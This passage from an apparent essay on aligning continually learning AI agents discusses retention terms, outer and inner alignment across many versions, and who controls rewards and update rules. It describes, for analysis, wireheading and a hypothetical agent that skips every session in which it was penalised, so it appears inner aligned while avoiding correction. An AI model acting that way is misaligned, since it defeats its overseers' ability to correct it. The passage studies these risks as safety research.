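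The retention term can work against a change that people want. For example, the shop used to pay refunds without receipts and now forbids them. Let p be the share of such requests that the agent pays. If the current loss is p², the retention term is (p − 1)² with weight λ, and the memory term is left out, the total is lowest at p = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, the agent still pays a fifth of the refunds that the shop has forbidden. The shop would do better to apply the retention term only to behaviour it still wants, such as honesty towards customers, but it would then have to decide which behaviours to include each time it changes a policy.

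Chan asks what a model should keep constant when its data and objectives change, and treats this as an open question. She draws on the philosopher Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web in which experience alters the edges while logic and other central commitments change least. A model built this way could keep the right core values through many updates if its developers had put them there at the start.

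### Which questions are old and which are new

Most of these proposals contain a form of the outer or inner question, with a date attached.

| Proposal | Outer question for each period | Inner question for each version | What the 2019 split leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the job as training | Does this job reward what people want? | Has the agent learned something the job didn't reward? | Who sets the reward after release |
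| Study reflection | Do people still endorse the values the agent was trained on? | Do its values still match them? | Change that comes from the agent's own reasoning |
| Watch for spread between copies | Does success at the job favour harmful notes? | Which copies have picked up another goal? | One copy's power to change the others |
| Keep updates bounded and readable | None | Can people see what has changed? | How far an update may go, and who can undo it |
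| Evaluate trajectories | Which profiles are undesirable? | None directly, since profiles describe behaviour | Where the update rule is likely to lead |
| Repeat the alignment training | Are the current preferences the right ones, and which old ones still apply? | Has the training changed the agent's goal? | How often to repeat it, and who may skip it |

The last column mostly concerns who or what may change the objective and the update rule. In the 2019 picture, the developer controls both, so this doesn't need to be stated. With the shop's refund agent, the manager can revise the refund policy, customers can supply ratings, the developer can alter the learning rate, and the agent can write notes that other copies read. The shop might let customers rate the agent but not decide how much their ratings count, and let the agent add notes but not delete the record of its updates. *Angles of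 attack for continual learning safety* similarly calls for people to keep enough control to undo an update.

These permissions matter even if the agent has passed every test of outer and inner alignment, because the results may not hold after someone changes the reward.

### Do the 2019 definitions need to change?

Someone who accepts the 2019 definitions could agree with nearly all of this and see no reason to revise them, because they don't specify who wrote the objective, how the system's goal arose or how long either will last. On this view, character training, readable notes and trajectory tests are practical ways to keep the two gaps closed, as adding levels with misplaced coins was in CoinRun.

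A reply beneath Subramani and colleagues' post gives this view some support. A commenter was surprised that they hadn't discussed wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. One of them agreed that they should have mentioned it but thought it less central, because a system with a sharp division between training and use could also gain access to its reward, and a continual learner might not. Control over the reward is therefore a separate issue from whether learning ever stops. The 2019 split also left this issue out for ordinary systems, where it mattered less because developers could usually assume they controlled the reward.

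The definitions still apply to a single version, but they help developers less with planning. With 720,000 versions a day, nobody could check the objective and the system's goal separately for each one. Developers would have to rely on the update rule to preserve what they had got right, and neither definition applies to an update rule.

The definitions work less well if the agent directs its own learning, which Subramani and colleagues expect to become more common. Suppose an agent can choose which sessions to learn from and skips every session in which it earned a penalty. Its goal might then match all the rewards it did learn from, so it would count as perfectly inner aligned by that standard.
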